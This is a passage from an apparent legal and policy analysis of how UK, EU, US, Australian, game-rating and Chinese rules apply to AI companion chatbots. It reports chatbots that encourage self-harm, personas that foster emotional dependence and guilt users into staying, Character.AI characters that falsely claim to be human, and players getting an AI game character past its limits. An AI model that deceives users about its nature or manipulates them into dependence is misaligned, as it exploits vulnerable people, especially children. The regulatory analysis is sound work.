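The third test covers services that publish pornography, which must use highly effective age assurance. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists pornographic images, video and audio as content covered by this duty, but not text. Much of the sexual content on companion chatbots is written. Explicit role-play in text does not trigger the duty, however young the user, but a single pornographic picture could.

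A chatbot that meets none of the three tests is outside the Act. In a statement on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that even a chatbot within the Act may produce content that the Act does not regulate. If a user asks an assistant for the news and it searches the web, the duties on search services apply to its answer, but they generally don't apply to its reply if she then says she is lonely and it responds without searching.

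### What Ofcom has done about chatbots

Ofcom made that statement because of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is available both on the social network X and as a separate service. In January 2026, people were using the Grok account on X to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, but said it could not investigate whether the standalone service was creating illegal images, because the Act's duties on illegal content cover only what users share with each other or find through search. It could only consider whether xAI had broken the rule on age checks for pornography. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, also attributes the different treatment of the two services to the Act's definitions.

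On 15 January 2026, Ofcom (2026) also announced an investigation into Novi Ltd, whose AI character site, Joi.com, is a dedicated companion service. The site had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*.

Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) cites section 12 of the Act, which requires user-to-user services to protect children from harmful content, and section 36, which requires a written assessment of whether children can access the service. Ofcom did not cite the duty on companies that publish their own pornography. It therefore seems to regard Joi.com as a service where users can encounter each other's content, though it hasn't published its reasoning. The case was still open in June 2026, and Ofcom had imposed no penalty. The case concerns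 only children's access to pornography, so Novi could settle it with good age checks without changing how attached adults become to the characters.

Ofcom has fined at least one other generative AI service, a "nudification" site that makes fake nude images and is not a companion chatbot either. Ofcom fined the company another £5,000 for failing to comply with a request for information.

### The 2026 changes and the current position

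Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) describes two Acts, passed in April 2026, that allow ministers to close the gap without another full Act of Parliament. The Crime and Policing Act lets them extend the online safety regime to illegal AI-generated content on any internet service that can produce it, whether or not users can share it. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act lets them restrict children's access to particular services or features, for example through age limits or curfews.

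As of December 2026, ministers had not used the first power. On 8 December the government began consulting on how to use it, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations will follow later that year. Until they take effect, a standalone chatbot that doesn't search the web, let users share content or generate pornographic images, video or audio remains outside the Act. Once the regulations apply, its provider will have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content or face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

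The new duties may cover some of the most serious conversations, those that encourage suicide or self-harm. DCMS includes both in the illegal content it wants to tackle, although Stephenson Harwood describes such material as dangerous but not illegal. The proposal clearly doesn't cover dependence, because a persona that repeatedly begs a user not to log off breaks no criminal law.

The government plans to deal with children's attachment separately. In July 2026, the science and technology department (DSIT) promised in *Growing up in the online world* to make chatbots impose regular breaks on users under 18. The government will also bar under-18s from chatbots that primarily offer sexualised content, and stop other chatbots from offering them sexual role-play. It has not yet decided how long the breaks should last or which chatbots must impose them.

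DSIT also says that the Act already covers most of the chatbots children use most. The gap is larger than this suggests. The Act covers many general assistants because they can search, and it leaves most of a child's personal conversation with them unregulated.

### User-made characters and public feeds

Many companion apps let users write a character and publish it for others to talk to. Fussell, then Ofcom's interim head of online safety, addressed this in an open letter in November 2024, after reports of chatbots that imitated real people, including some who had died. Ofcom treats an app that makes one user's chatbot available to others as a user-to-user service, and whatever that chatbot produces as user-generated content. It also treats an app as a user-to-user service if several people can talk to the same bot in a group chat.

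Treating the output of user-made chatbots as user content is useful to a regulator, but it stretches the idea of authorship. A user who publishes a jealous pirate captain character may have written only a name and a paragraph of instructions, while the company's model generates every line that the next user reads. Those lines are regulated as user content, but the same lines produced by the company's official persona in a private chat are not. In the United States, a company might welcome this classification, because federal law gives services broad immunity for content that their users supply.

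A public feed can add much heavier duties. The UK government laid regulations on 8 December 2026 that will keep under-16s off certain social media services from 26 May 2027. According to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), they apply where users can view each other's content and the service has an infinite feed. They also apply if the service combines persuasive features, such as visible likes or recommendation algorithms, with a prominent way for users to interact.

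A companion app with an endless scroll of other people's characters and chats would seem to meet the first version of the test. This design is realistic, since Character.AI launched a social feed in August 2025. The government expects to cover mostly conventional services such as TikTok, Instagram and Discord, and Ofcom will publish the list in May. A companion maker could probably avoid the ban by removing the feed, without changing the persona.

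### The European and American tests

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a service's duties also depend on its users' content, but the test for the main social media duties is stricter. A service that merely stores information for its users is a hosting service, with fairly light duties such as handling reports of illegal content. It becomes an online platform if, at a user's request, it also disseminates that information to the public, meaning to a potentially unlimited number of people. A service that lets two friends share a private chat with a bot could meet the British test but not this one.

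A private companion is therefore at most a hosting service for what the user types or uploads, and it is doubtful whether the model's replies count as information "provided by" the user. An app with a public gallery of characters is much more likely to be an online platform, which must protect the privacy, safety and security of minors and must not design its interface to deceive or manipulate users. Small companies, roughly those with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover of no more than €10 million, are exempt from those duties, so a startup could be exempt even if its companion has a large and devoted following.

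The EU's strictest duties, including yearly assessments of risks to mental well-being, apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. As in Britain, an assistant that people confide in may therefore come under such rules only because it also offers search.

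American states have used two quite different tests. Some laws, such as Texas's SCOPE Act, cover services that connect users by letting them interact socially, create a public or semi-public profile, and post content that others can see. Laws in California and New York restrict "addictive feeds" for minors, which they define as feeds that recommend media users generated or shared, so a purely private companion has no such feed.

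In December 2024 the Texas attorney general announced investigations of the companion chatbot maker Character.AI and fourteen other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord, under the SCOPE Act and the state's data privacy law. Character.AI is a plausible target because its users have profiles and publish characters. The argument that the Act applies would be much weaker for an app with only private chats, and an investigation does not establish that it covers either kind of app.

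Children's design codes use a test that suits chatbots better. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 applies to businesses whose online services children are likely to access, whether or not users can reach each other. Maryland passed a similar law in 2024. Both could cover companion chatbots and general assistants, and both require companies to assess the risks their designs pose to children and to set strong privacy defaults. But a federal judge blocked California's Act in March 2025 on free speech grounds, and the state appealed. Maryland's law also drew an industry lawsuit.

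### How far the duties help

Moderation rules depend on a harmful post staying online long enough for someone to report it and the company to remove it. A companion chatbot's only reader sees a harmful reply before anyone can report it, so the company would have to filter replies before sending them. Breaches are also hard to discover because the chats are private. DCMS notes that the conversations often last for hours, out of sight of parents and regulators.

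Limits on feeds and on contact by strangers are even less relevant to dependence. They could protect a child from an adult who meets her through a character gallery, but they would not restrict a persona that remembers her secrets and messages her when she stays away, because the persona has no feed and is not another user.

Some social network duties also suit companion chatbots. The Online Safety Act requires user-to-user services that children are likely to access to consider features that affect how much children use them, such as videos that play automatically. Unprompted messages from a persona are an obvious equivalent, and a written risk assessment would force the company to examine them. But the Act's safety duties mainly concern harmful content, and a companion can cause dependence through a long series of messages that would each look harmless to a moderator.

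Default settings may be useful too. The UK government will require social media services to mute notifications overnight for 16- and 17-year-olds, unless the teenagers change the setting. DSIT cites an Ofcom experiment in which 95% of participants on a mock platform kept their default safety settings. A similar default could stop companion chatbots from messaging teenagers overnight. Users might be less likely to keep it, though, because the persona could ask them to turn it off.

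The planned British rules on sexual chatbots have a different weakness. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) argues that they target romance, while teenagers mostly use AI as a confidant. McStay and Vian Bakir surveyed 1,009 British teenagers who used AI for companionship, of whom 78% reported using ChatGPT. About 5% gave romance or sex as a reason for using AI, while just over half had confided something serious at least once. Two-thirds said AI had no effect on their friendships, and 7% were withdrawing into these relationships. The figures are self-reported, but they fit the pattern in the Australian survey. *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), by the law firm CMS, also warns that the ban may miss general companion apps and user-made characters.

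McStay would regulate "emulated empathy", meaning design that makes a system appear to care as a person does. Such a rule would address the source of attachment more directly than a ban on erotica, but he concedes that emulated empathy would be extraordinarily hard to define in a statute. Like the functional test for medical devices, the rule would also cover most general assistants.

### Age checks

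Eight in ten British children use AI chatbots, according to news that accompanied Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026). The makers of dedicated companion chatbots have often made little effort to find out which users are children, and *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) found that most companion platforms lacked adequate age safeguards. Romantic and sexual sites received 44% of British visits to companion sites, compared with 30% worldwide.

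Critics doubt that borrowing age checks from social media will help. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that age verification and bans cut children off from a technology's benefits instead of targeting its risks. DSIT also cites research by the charity Internet Matters in which 32% of children admitted bypassing age checks. At a hearing in November 2026 (Communications and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026), the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties began.

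The evasion figures are weaker evidence against age checks than they appear. The most common method, used by 13% of children, was giving a false birthdate, which works only where a service doesn't verify age. Another 9% had borrowed someone else's account, which is harder to prevent. The disappointing figures on exposure reflect the whole regime, including moderation and recommendation systems, so they do not isolate the effect of age checks. Enforcement can at least get companies to install checks. Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd's compliance* records that a pornography company introduced them on all 18 sites under investigation after Ofcom penalised it, though it had not yet paid £8,000 in daily penalties.

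Privacy is the more serious objection for companion chatbots. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) lists privacy and overreaching age gates among the main complaints about the British regime. A leak that tied a person's passport to months of sexual or despairing conversation would be far worse than one showing that they had opened a forum account.

A company can reduce that risk by using a separate provider that tells it only whether the user is old enough. The UK's data protection regulator reviewed 14 age assurance providers and concluded that checks need not threaten privacy, according to Smalley (2026), in *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media*. Some adults may not need a new check, because a linked credit card or a sufficiently old account could be enough for social media, according to DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026). But the regulator found only that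 checks can be done without threatening privacy, and a small companion startup may not choose the most careful provider.

Age checks are easiest to justify when they guard a particular feature, such as a paid sexual mode. They are harder to justify for a whole general assistant, where they could also keep a teenager from getting help with homework. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) notes that legislators did not write existing age assurance laws with chatbots in mind. Age checks also do not protect adults who are dependent on a chatbot.

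### The sample products

Without its gallery, the sample app is a private conversation between one user and the company's model. If its romantic mode produces only text and it never searches the web, it is outside the Online Safety Act for now. If it produced pictures or voice messages that amounted to pornography, the company would have to check users' ages. Points and gifts do not bring the app under the Act, because users buy the gifts for the persona, not for each other.

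The gallery makes the app a user-to-user service, so its maker must assess the risks of illegal content, work out whether children are likely to use the app and protect those who do. The text-only romantic mode would still not trigger the Act's age checks for pornography, because the user-to-user rules also exclude written pornography. Published characters that encouraged suicide or eating disorders would be a much bigger legal problem.

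The sample assistant does not connect users to each other, so how British law treats it depends on features unrelated to its warm tone. Web search would bring it under the law as a search service, and a button for sharing chats with other users could make it a user-to-user service.

| Product | UK Online Safety Act, December 2026 | EU Digital Services Act | US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| App without gallery | Outside if it has no search or non-text pornography | At most a hosting service | Probably outside social media laws; within design codes if children are likely to use it |
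| App with gallery | User-to-user service, but the official persona's private replies stay unregulated | Probably an online platform, with an exemption for small companies | Possibly within social media laws; design codes as above |
| Assistant without search or sharing | Outside if it cannot generate non-text pornography | At most a hosting service | Probably outside social media laws; within design codes if children are likely to use it |
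| Assistant with web search | Search service for the answers it searches for | Possibly a search engine | Same as without search |

The maker of the sample app could therefore avoid most of its current duties under British law by deleting the gallery. Users attached to the official persona would notice no difference in their conversations, but those who preferred a gallery character would lose it.

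## Australia's online safety codes for AI companions

Australia also regulates companion chatbots through its online safety law, where the main test is what a chatbot can generate. It does not matter whether users can reach each other. The Australian regulator, eSafety, can therefore act against sexual role-play in a private text chat, which Ofcom currently cannot do. The rules for companions took effect on 9 March 2026 and protect children from sexual, violent and self-harm material, but they do very little about emotional attachment.

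### How an existing regime came to cover companions

The Online Safety Act 2021 divides the online industry into eight sections, including social media, messaging, search engines and app stores. Most other websites and apps are "designated internet services", and this category usually includes standalone companion chatbots. Industry associations draft a code for each section, and eSafety registers it, which makes it enforceable. Under the common terms in eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025), a service that could fall under several codes must follow only the one closest to its predominant purpose.

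The codes came in two phases. The first deals with the worst material, such as child sexual exploitation and terrorist content, and has applied since December 2024, according to government briefings in eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026). The second deals with material that adults may generally see but children should not. Companion apps were already designated internet services, so the industry's drafters only had to write a definition that covered them, and Parliament did not have to pass a companion chatbot law.

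That definition is in eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025). It covers any "high impact generative AI" service, meaning one that uses machine learning models to let people produce material and that someone could use to generate any of five restricted kinds:

- pornography
- explicit descriptions of sexual activity
- encouragement of, or instructions for, suicide, self-injury or eating disorders
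- realistic images of extreme violence
- encouragement of, or instructions for, killing or seriously injuring someone

According to a note, the definition covers companion chatbots that meet this test. "Material" includes text and speech, so a written romantic mode can bring an app within the definition even if the app produces no images.

A service stays out of this high impact category if its controls make the risk of generating restricted material "immaterial", a word the codes do not define. The code still applies to it as a designated internet service, but its duties are usually lighter. It normally has to assess the risk that children will encounter pornography or self-harm material on the service. If that risk is low, its main remaining duty is to tell eSafety about changes that would significantly affect the risk of children generating such material with AI.

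Australia's code gives companies a better incentive than the tests in medical device and social network law. A maker can avoid those tests by changing a slogan or deleting a gallery, without changing the chatbot's conversations. To leave the code's high impact category, it has to make the chatbot reliably unable to produce the harmful material, which is the code's purpose.

A narrower definition applies to chatbots built into social media and messaging services. An "AI companion chatbot feature" must be able to generate restricted material and be designed to simulate a friendship or an intimate relationship. eSafety distinguishes such features from assistants focused on productivity. The same assistant could therefore meet the definition for standalone services on its own website but not the companion definition inside a messaging app. When Australian children have personal conversations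 with chatbots, they mostly use ordinary assistants, so a test based on design would miss many of those conversations. The standalone test avoids this problem only because it does not consider relationships.

### Risk tiers and duties

The provider of a high impact service must assess how likely Australian children are to generate each restricted kind of material on the service. The same chatbot may pose a high risk for sexual text and a low risk for violent images. The provider must consider how many children use the service, what the service can do and which controls it has, and must record its method and reasons. Providers had six months from the start of the code to complete their first assessment. If a service's main purpose is to generate one of the restricted kinds of material, it is automatically placed in the highest tier for that kind.

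| Risk | Main duties for generated material under the code |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 (high) | Check ages before users can enter the service or generate the material; test whether the checks work; publish safety information, including how to reach counselling |
| Tier 2 (moderate) | Either check ages in the same way, or block the material, test the models regularly and fix the problems found |
| Tiers 1 and 2 | Enforce clear terms, offer reporting tools, have enough qualified safety staff and report to eSafety on request |
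| Tier 3 (low) | None of these measures |

The codes accept several kinds of age check, including photo identification, facial age estimation, credit card checks and confirmation by a parent, but a user's own statement of age is not enough. The duty to check age applies only where checks are technically feasible and reasonably practicable, and a check that some children get round is not necessarily inadequate. eSafety adds in its privacy advice that government identification cannot be the only option.

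The duty to provide crisis information is weaker than eSafety suggests when it says the codes require companions to provide "appropriate crisis and mental health information and services". The code requires a Tier 1 provider to set up a place, on or through the service, that tells users how to contact counselling and support. It suggests pop-up notices only as guidance. A Tier 1 provider could probably comply with a help page that a suicidal user never opens, and a Tier 2 provider does not need even a help page. Search engines have a stricter duty: when someone searches for suicide material, the first result must be a referral to support, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*.

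The codes protect adults much less than children. Once a Tier 1 provider has checked that a user is over 18, its age assurance duty does not stop the chatbot from encouraging that user to self-harm, though other laws may. This is a serious limit because some of the deaths that families have linked to chatbots were of adults.

eSafety can order a provider to comply with the code, and a provider that disobeys faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million per breach. eSafety can also act through the companies that bring users to a service. It can send delisting notices to search engines, which is useful against a foreign company that ignores its letters. App stores have a code of their own and must stop under-18s from downloading apps rated R18+, Australia's adults-only rating. They must also make sure that apps carry the right rating. Apple announced tighter age checks for R18+ apps in Australia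 in February 2026.

### The notices to four companion companies

On 16 October 2025, before the code took effect, eSafety used a different power to require Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to report on how they had met the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations from July to September that year. The expectations describe the steps that online services should take to keep users safe. eSafety cannot enforce the expectations themselves, but it says companies that fail to answer its notices can face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

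eSafety described the four as among the most popular companions with Australian children, though only about 1% of children had used Chai and fewer than that had used Nomi or Chub AI. It did not send a notice to ChatGPT, which far more children use. In a briefing prepared for a parliamentary hearing, eSafety explained that it weighs factors such as Australian usage and publicly available safety information, and that more than four recipients would slow the work down. That is a reasonable way to run an inquiry, but the findings describe only a small part of children's use of AI for company.

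eSafety published the answers in March 2026 in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. All four companies had relied on app store ratings or on users to state their own age, and none used sentiment analysis, which looks for signs that a user's mood is worsening. Their other safeguards varied widely.

Character.AI had the most protection. It checked users' prompts and the chatbot's replies on all relevant models, gave under-18s a more restricted version and directed users to help when it detected self-harm. It had 37 people working on safety, including 16 moderators, and nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia alone. But when it detected prompts for new child sexual abuse material, it neither banned the users nor reported the prompts to the American clearing house for such cases. In early 2026 it introduced age checks in Australia and stopped offering open-ended chat to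 under-18s there.

Nomi had seven staff, none of them dedicated to safety. It did not check prompts for self-harm or pornography on half of its models, including its proprietary one. Users who repeatedly asked for child sexual abuse material received a seven-day suspension, which eSafety considered inadequate. Nomi said that a properly trained model could recognise distress and respond with empathy without a separate detection system. It later gave its chatbots a hidden instruction to reject child abuse material and encouragement of self-harm, and committed to further age checks.

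**Chai** reported the equivalent of six and a half safety staff and took no action against users it found to be under age. eSafety concluded that Chai did not direct users to support when their prompts mentioned self-harm. Chai said it passed such messages to a different model, which offered "resources and de-escalation". eSafety did not explain the discrepancy. By 8 March 2026, the day before the code took effect, Chai had ended free access in Australia, so people there now need a subscription to chat.

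Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff and no tools for checking what its chatbots produced. It relied on models that it believed were less likely to generate adult content. From July 2025 it blocked explicit characters for Australian users, but searches for some of those characters returned a message advising users to use a VPN, which can hide a user's location. It blocked Australia entirely on 1 October 2025.

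Most of these failings occurred before the code applied, so they do not prove that anyone broke it. But standards from the first phase already required companion companies to report child sexual abuse material, and neither Chai nor Nomi said that it had done so.

### Why the companies changed

Three of the four companies had changed their service in Australia within about five months of the notices, and the fourth had promised to. The notices cannot explain all of these changes, because Chub AI left two weeks before eSafety sent them. eSafety's announcement places the withdrawal after the notices, but its full report gives the earlier date. Based on the briefings, a better explanation may be that eSafety was already discussing child protection with Chub AI when the company decided to leave. eSafety had also registered the code three weeks earlier.

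Character.AI's restrictions are weaker evidence of Australia's influence, because the company restricted under-18s worldwide while families were suing it in the United States. Chai's paywall is probably the clearest response to the code, because it arrived a day before the deadline, although the company may also have had commercial reasons. The paywall may not keep children out. A credit card check is an accepted form of age assurance, but a teenager might pay with a gift card or through a parent's app store account.

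The published answers also depend on the companies' honesty, because eSafety did no technical tests to check them. Every model can have a safety filter that still fails often, and none of the companies could supply a full set of error rates and confidence scores for its tools. In November 2026 the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, argued that company assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work. She called for stronger powers to examine systems independently, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

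### Enforcement since March 2026

eSafety's first enforcement action under the new codes concerned a "nudify" service rather than a companion. About two months after the codes took effect, eSafety (2026) gave the Argentina-based provider 14 days to protect children or risk penalties and delisting from search engines. The provider had not replied to earlier letters, and its site was receiving nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month.

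eSafety does not appear to have issued a public direction or penalty against a dedicated companion so far. That could mean the companies now comply, or that nobody has tested them thoroughly. The code gives eSafety a way to find out more, since it can demand a written compliance report from higher-risk services, but no company has to submit its first one before March 2027.

Australians may still be able to use a service that has withdrawn from the country. A geo-block usually works by checking a user's internet address, so someone with a VPN may be able to get round it, as Chub AI had openly suggested for its blocked characters. Three nudify services that left Australia in late 2025, after eSafety acted against them, later relaunched under a new owner with compulsory age checks and other safeguards. For the regulator, this was arguably a better result than a block that determined users could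 evade.

### The gap on dependence

The five restricted kinds of material don't include emotional dependence, and no measure in the code forbids a persona from telling a 13-year-old every night that it misses her and feels hurt when she logs off. Children's emotional conversations with AI also appear to be more common than sexual ones. In eSafety's survey, 22% of all child users had talked to an AI about their feelings or challenges in their lives, while 4% of teenage users said an AI had talked to them about kissing or sex.

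Parliament has since tried to close this gap through a wider law, the Digital Duty of Care, which it passed on 25 November 2026. In October the lower house had expanded the bill's list of harms to include any chatbot material or conduct that simulates emotional intimacy and encourages a child to depend on it "in place of human relationships". This wording comes from Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment does not ban children from using chatbots.

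The wording is narrow because eSafety would have to show that the chatbot both simulated intimacy and encouraged the user to depend on it rather than on other people. This would be easy to show if a persona told a lonely child to stop seeing her friends, but much harder if it was simply kind and always available, even if she gradually stopped seeing them anyway. The evidence would probably be in months of private chats, which makes the Commissioner's request for better access to company systems more important.

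The new law has stronger remedies than the codes. A company could face a penalty of up to 5% of its global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that individuals will be able to sue for damages and that annual risk assessments must cover "addictive tools". It also reports that the law supersedes the industry codes, so restricted material may not remain the main test for long. The opposition calls the law a threat to free speech and has promised to repeal it if it wins the 2028 election.

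### The sample products under the code

The sample app's romantic mode is its main problem in Australia. If the mode can produce explicit sexual text, the app is a high impact generative AI service and probably belongs in Tier 1 for that material. The maker would have to check users' ages, but it could do so when they try to open the romantic mode and leave the rest of the app unrestricted. It would have to assess the risk of self-harm material separately. Because the app's agreeable persona talks to unhappy teenagers at night, the app could plausibly fall into Tier 2 for self-harm material, in which case the maker must block that material or check users' ages.

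The slogan, points, gifts and unprompted messages do not affect whether the app counts as a high impact service. The gallery usually makes little difference, but if users posted pornographic pictures there, the maker would have extra duties concerning access to them. If the gallery became the app's main purpose, the social media code might apply instead.

The sample assistant can stay out of the high impact category if its safeguards reliably prevent it from generating restricted material. The code would still apply, but probably only with the light duties of the lowest tier. The assistant's memory, its warm tone and its users' attachment to it do not affect its category. If its maker added an adult mode, the assistant would come under the same rules as the app.

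| Product | Position under the 2026 code | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| App with an explicit romantic mode | High impact service, probably Tier 1 for sexual text | Age checks before a user can open the mode |
| App with mild romance and reliable safeguards | Outside the high impact category if the remaining risk is immaterial | Probably only light duties, even if children become dependent |
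| Assistant with reliable safeguards | Outside the high impact category on the same condition | Same as for the mild app |
| Assistant with an explicit adult mode | High impact service, probably Tier 1 for sexual text | Age checks before a user can open the mode |

The Digital Duty of Care could treat the mild app and the assistant differently. The app's maker has more reason to worry about the new wording on dependence, because the app's persona simulates intimacy by design and sends messages that draw children back. The assistant's maker could argue that a warm tone is not simulated intimacy, but that would be harder to argue if the assistant told a child that it loved her.

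## Games, fiction and free speech

When companion chatbots are accused of simulating intimacy, their makers can respond that romance games do the same thing legally. If a companion counts as a game or interactive fiction, its maker deals mainly with age-rating boards and app stores, which seldom restrict what adults can use. The comparison also matters in American constitutional law because the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that video games are protected speech.

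### The case for calling a companion a game

Much of what people do with companions is play. They write scenes with pirates or detectives, take a part themselves and rewrite a line they dislike. Many apps add points, levels and gifts. Character.AI has presented its chatbots as entertainment in its marketing and in court. WDRB, a local broadcaster, reports that Kentucky's attorney general, who sued the company, quoted its promise of "harmless chatbots for interactive entertainment". In a suit over Sewell Setzer's death, the company compared its chatbots' replies to video games and fictional characters, according to ALEC, a conservative group that drafts model state laws.

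The comparison with games works less well when users talk as themselves. Someone who plays a detective can leave the detective's problems behind when she closes the game. If she tells a persona about her mother's illness, the persona is still playing a part but she is not. She can have both conversations in the same app in one evening, and no one could tell from its points and gifts which one she is having.

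Fiction also relies on the audience knowing it is fiction. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips prints chats from November 2026 in which Character.AI characters answered the question "Are you human?" One said yes, and a character based on Oscar Wilde said he was "quite human, I assure you". That would be a joke from an actor playing Wilde, but a confused user who asks sincerely gets a false answer, even if a notice elsewhere on the screen corrects it.

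### What age ratings measure

Most European countries use the Pan-European Game Information (PEGI) system, which Osborne Clarke's *Games with loot boxes get 16-plus age rating in Europe* (2026) describes as compulsory and legally enforced in the UK and much of the EU. PEGI age ratings used to depend on content such as violence and sex. Since June 2026 they have also depended on purchases, paid random items, communication features and features that encourage people to keep playing, according to RPC's *PEGI updates age ratings and interactive risk criteria for video games* (2026). The minimum ages below come from Greenberg Traurig's *PEGI Updates EU Video Game Age-Rating System* (2026) and Particle.news' *PEGI Sets New Age Ratings for Loot Boxes, In‑Game Purchases*.

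| Feature in a game | Usual minimum rating | Likely equivalent in a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for returning | PEGI 7 | Points for chatting every day |
| Penalties for staying away | PEGI 12 | Lost points or a lower relationship level |
| Offers limited by time or quantity | PEGI 12 | A gift for the persona on sale for one day |
| Paid random items | PEGI 16, sometimes 18 | A paid mystery gift |

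PEGI's criteria address the causes of dependence more directly than Australia's list of restricted material does. But PEGI would have to decide whether a persona penalises the user by saying it felt abandoned. If only lost points count as a penalty, a company could have the persona reproach the user instead, which may work better on a lonely teenager. And because a rating only informs parents and limits sales to children, the maker can keep the feature.

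Even so, ratings affect sales, and makers respond to them. Germany's rating body, the USK, adopted similar criteria earlier. It applied at least one of them to about 30% of the games it received, and about a third of those, or roughly one in ten of all games received, got a higher rating, according to Bird & Bird's *PEGI age rating classification update*.

The ESRB, the American ratings board, has no plans to rate anything beyond content and context, WN Hub reports. In *The ESRB Won't Follow PEGI in New Ratings Rules Over Loot Boxes*, Wccftech expects the next EA Sports FC football game to be rated PEGI 16 in Europe and "E for Everyone" in the US. The ESRB does publish separate notices about purchases, location sharing, unrestricted internet access and interaction between users, but none of them describes a character whose lines an AI model writes during play.

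Companion apps mostly reach people through app stores, which rate all apps, not only games. On Google Play, the developer answers a questionnaire and an automated system produces ratings for different regions. Apple has its own age ratings, from 4+ to 18+. It tells developers to consider how chatbots affect the frequency of sensitive content in an app, but developers still make the estimate themselves. That instruction is about as close as any major rating scheme comes to a policy on open-ended AI dialogue.

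According to the lawsuit by Setzer's mother, Apple's store rated Character.AI 12+ until about July 2024, months after his death, and 17+ after that. The four companies that eSafety questioned had all relied on such ratings or on the age users gave, so a wrong rating could remove one of the few barriers between a child and an adult product.

### Why ratings suit fixed works

Ratings work best when someone can inspect the whole product. A large open-world game can contain more than 100,000 lines of dialogue, according to the ESA, the American games industry's trade body, but its publisher can list them all before release. A companion chatbot generates its lines in response to what the user writes, so its maker can't list them in advance and may never see them.

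Rating bodies were already struggling with the number of games. In a June 2026 briefing, PEGI (2026) counted tens of thousands of games in console stores, hundreds of thousands in mobile stores, many of them continually updated, and millions on platforms where users make games. PEGI has a "parental guidance" label for apps with a broad and unpredictable range of material, such as social networks. That label would be accurate for a companion chatbot, but it doesn't give parents a recommended age.

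Game companies have met the same problem on a smaller scale. In May 2025 Epic Games added a talking AI version of Darth Vader to Fortnite. Players quickly got it to swear, and Epic then corrected it. When Valve opened its PC game store, Steam, to AI content in January 2024, it required developers of games that generate material during play to describe their guardrails, and it barred adult sexual content generated that way. Valve's approach suits companions better than an ordinary rating because it covers the limits on what the software may produce. But someone would have to test those limits again after each model update, and over long conversations as well as short ones.

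### China's licences and play limits

China regulates games much more strictly. A publisher needs approval from the National Press and Publication Administration before selling a game, and submits the game's text for review. Since September 2021, online game companies may serve under-18s only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. They must register players under their real names. Earlier rules also cap children's spending, so a 15-year-old may spend no more than 200 yuan a month on a game.

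China's video game rules apply to romance games such as *Love and Deepspace*, in which players date scripted men. Censors can read a game's script and object to a scene, but an AI boyfriend has no complete script to submit. Chinese companion apps generally operate without a game licence, under the country's rules for generative AI and now also its rules on human-like AI. A teenager may therefore face a tighter time limit on a romance game than on a companion app that can respond to anything she says.

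China's limit on children's gaming time would reduce heavy use of companion chatbots if it applied to them and children obeyed it, but it was designed for a leisure activity. A child who depends on a companion at night would lose access when she most wanted it.

### California's video-game exclusion

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, excludes some video game characters. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), the bot must be a feature of a video game, give only replies related to the game, and be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct or keep up a dialogue on unrelated topics. Law firms read these conditions as limits on what the bot can do, whatever its maker intended. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* says the bot "must not be able to" discuss the listed subjects, and Bass,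 Berry & Sims likewise describes the exclusion as covering non-player characters that are not capable of discussing them.

A scripted game character, such as a blacksmith that selects from 200 written lines, probably does not need the exclusion, because it does not generate adaptive, human-like replies and so is unlikely to be a companion chatbot. Its writer can give it a speech about grief or suicide without bringing it under the law.

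A video game innkeeper that runs on a language model is harder to classify. Players can type anything, and if the innkeeper helps one of them with worries about an exam, the conversation is no longer about the game. The developer can add filters, but a player who gets past them once has some evidence that the innkeeper "can" discuss the forbidden subject, and the statute sets no acceptable failure rate. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the innkeeper is a companion only if it meets the main definition, which depends on its capacity to meet social needs. It might not meet that definition if it forgets every player overnight.

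In a romance game, an AI suitor could remember a player's choices, declare his love and court her for months while staying inside the exclusion. The statute takes its definition of "sexually explicit conduct" from a federal criminal law that covers intercourse and similar acts, so a kiss does not count. The game's maker would have trouble if the suitor asked about the player's real day at school. It could argue that the relationship is the game, so her day is related to it, but a court would have good reason to reject that argument because it would let every companion app call itself a game.

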